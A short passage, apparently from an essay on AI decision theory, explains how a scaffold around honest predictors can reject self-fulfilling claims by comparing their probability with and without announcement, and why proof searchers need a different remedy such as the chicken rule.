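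With honest predictors, the scaffold could still run a better search. It could ask how likely each claim is if the newspaper announces it and if the newspaper says nothing, then keep only claims that pass both times. In the earlier model, a typical influenceable claim would score 60% on the first question and 0.1% on the second, so the scaffold would reject it.

A planner couldn't use this comparison, because its plans are meant to come true only if it adopts them. Proof searchers need a different remedy, because a searcher's own code determines whether anyone acts on its proof. The chicken rule works for them by changing which statements are provable, and it doesn't require an estimate of how people would react.
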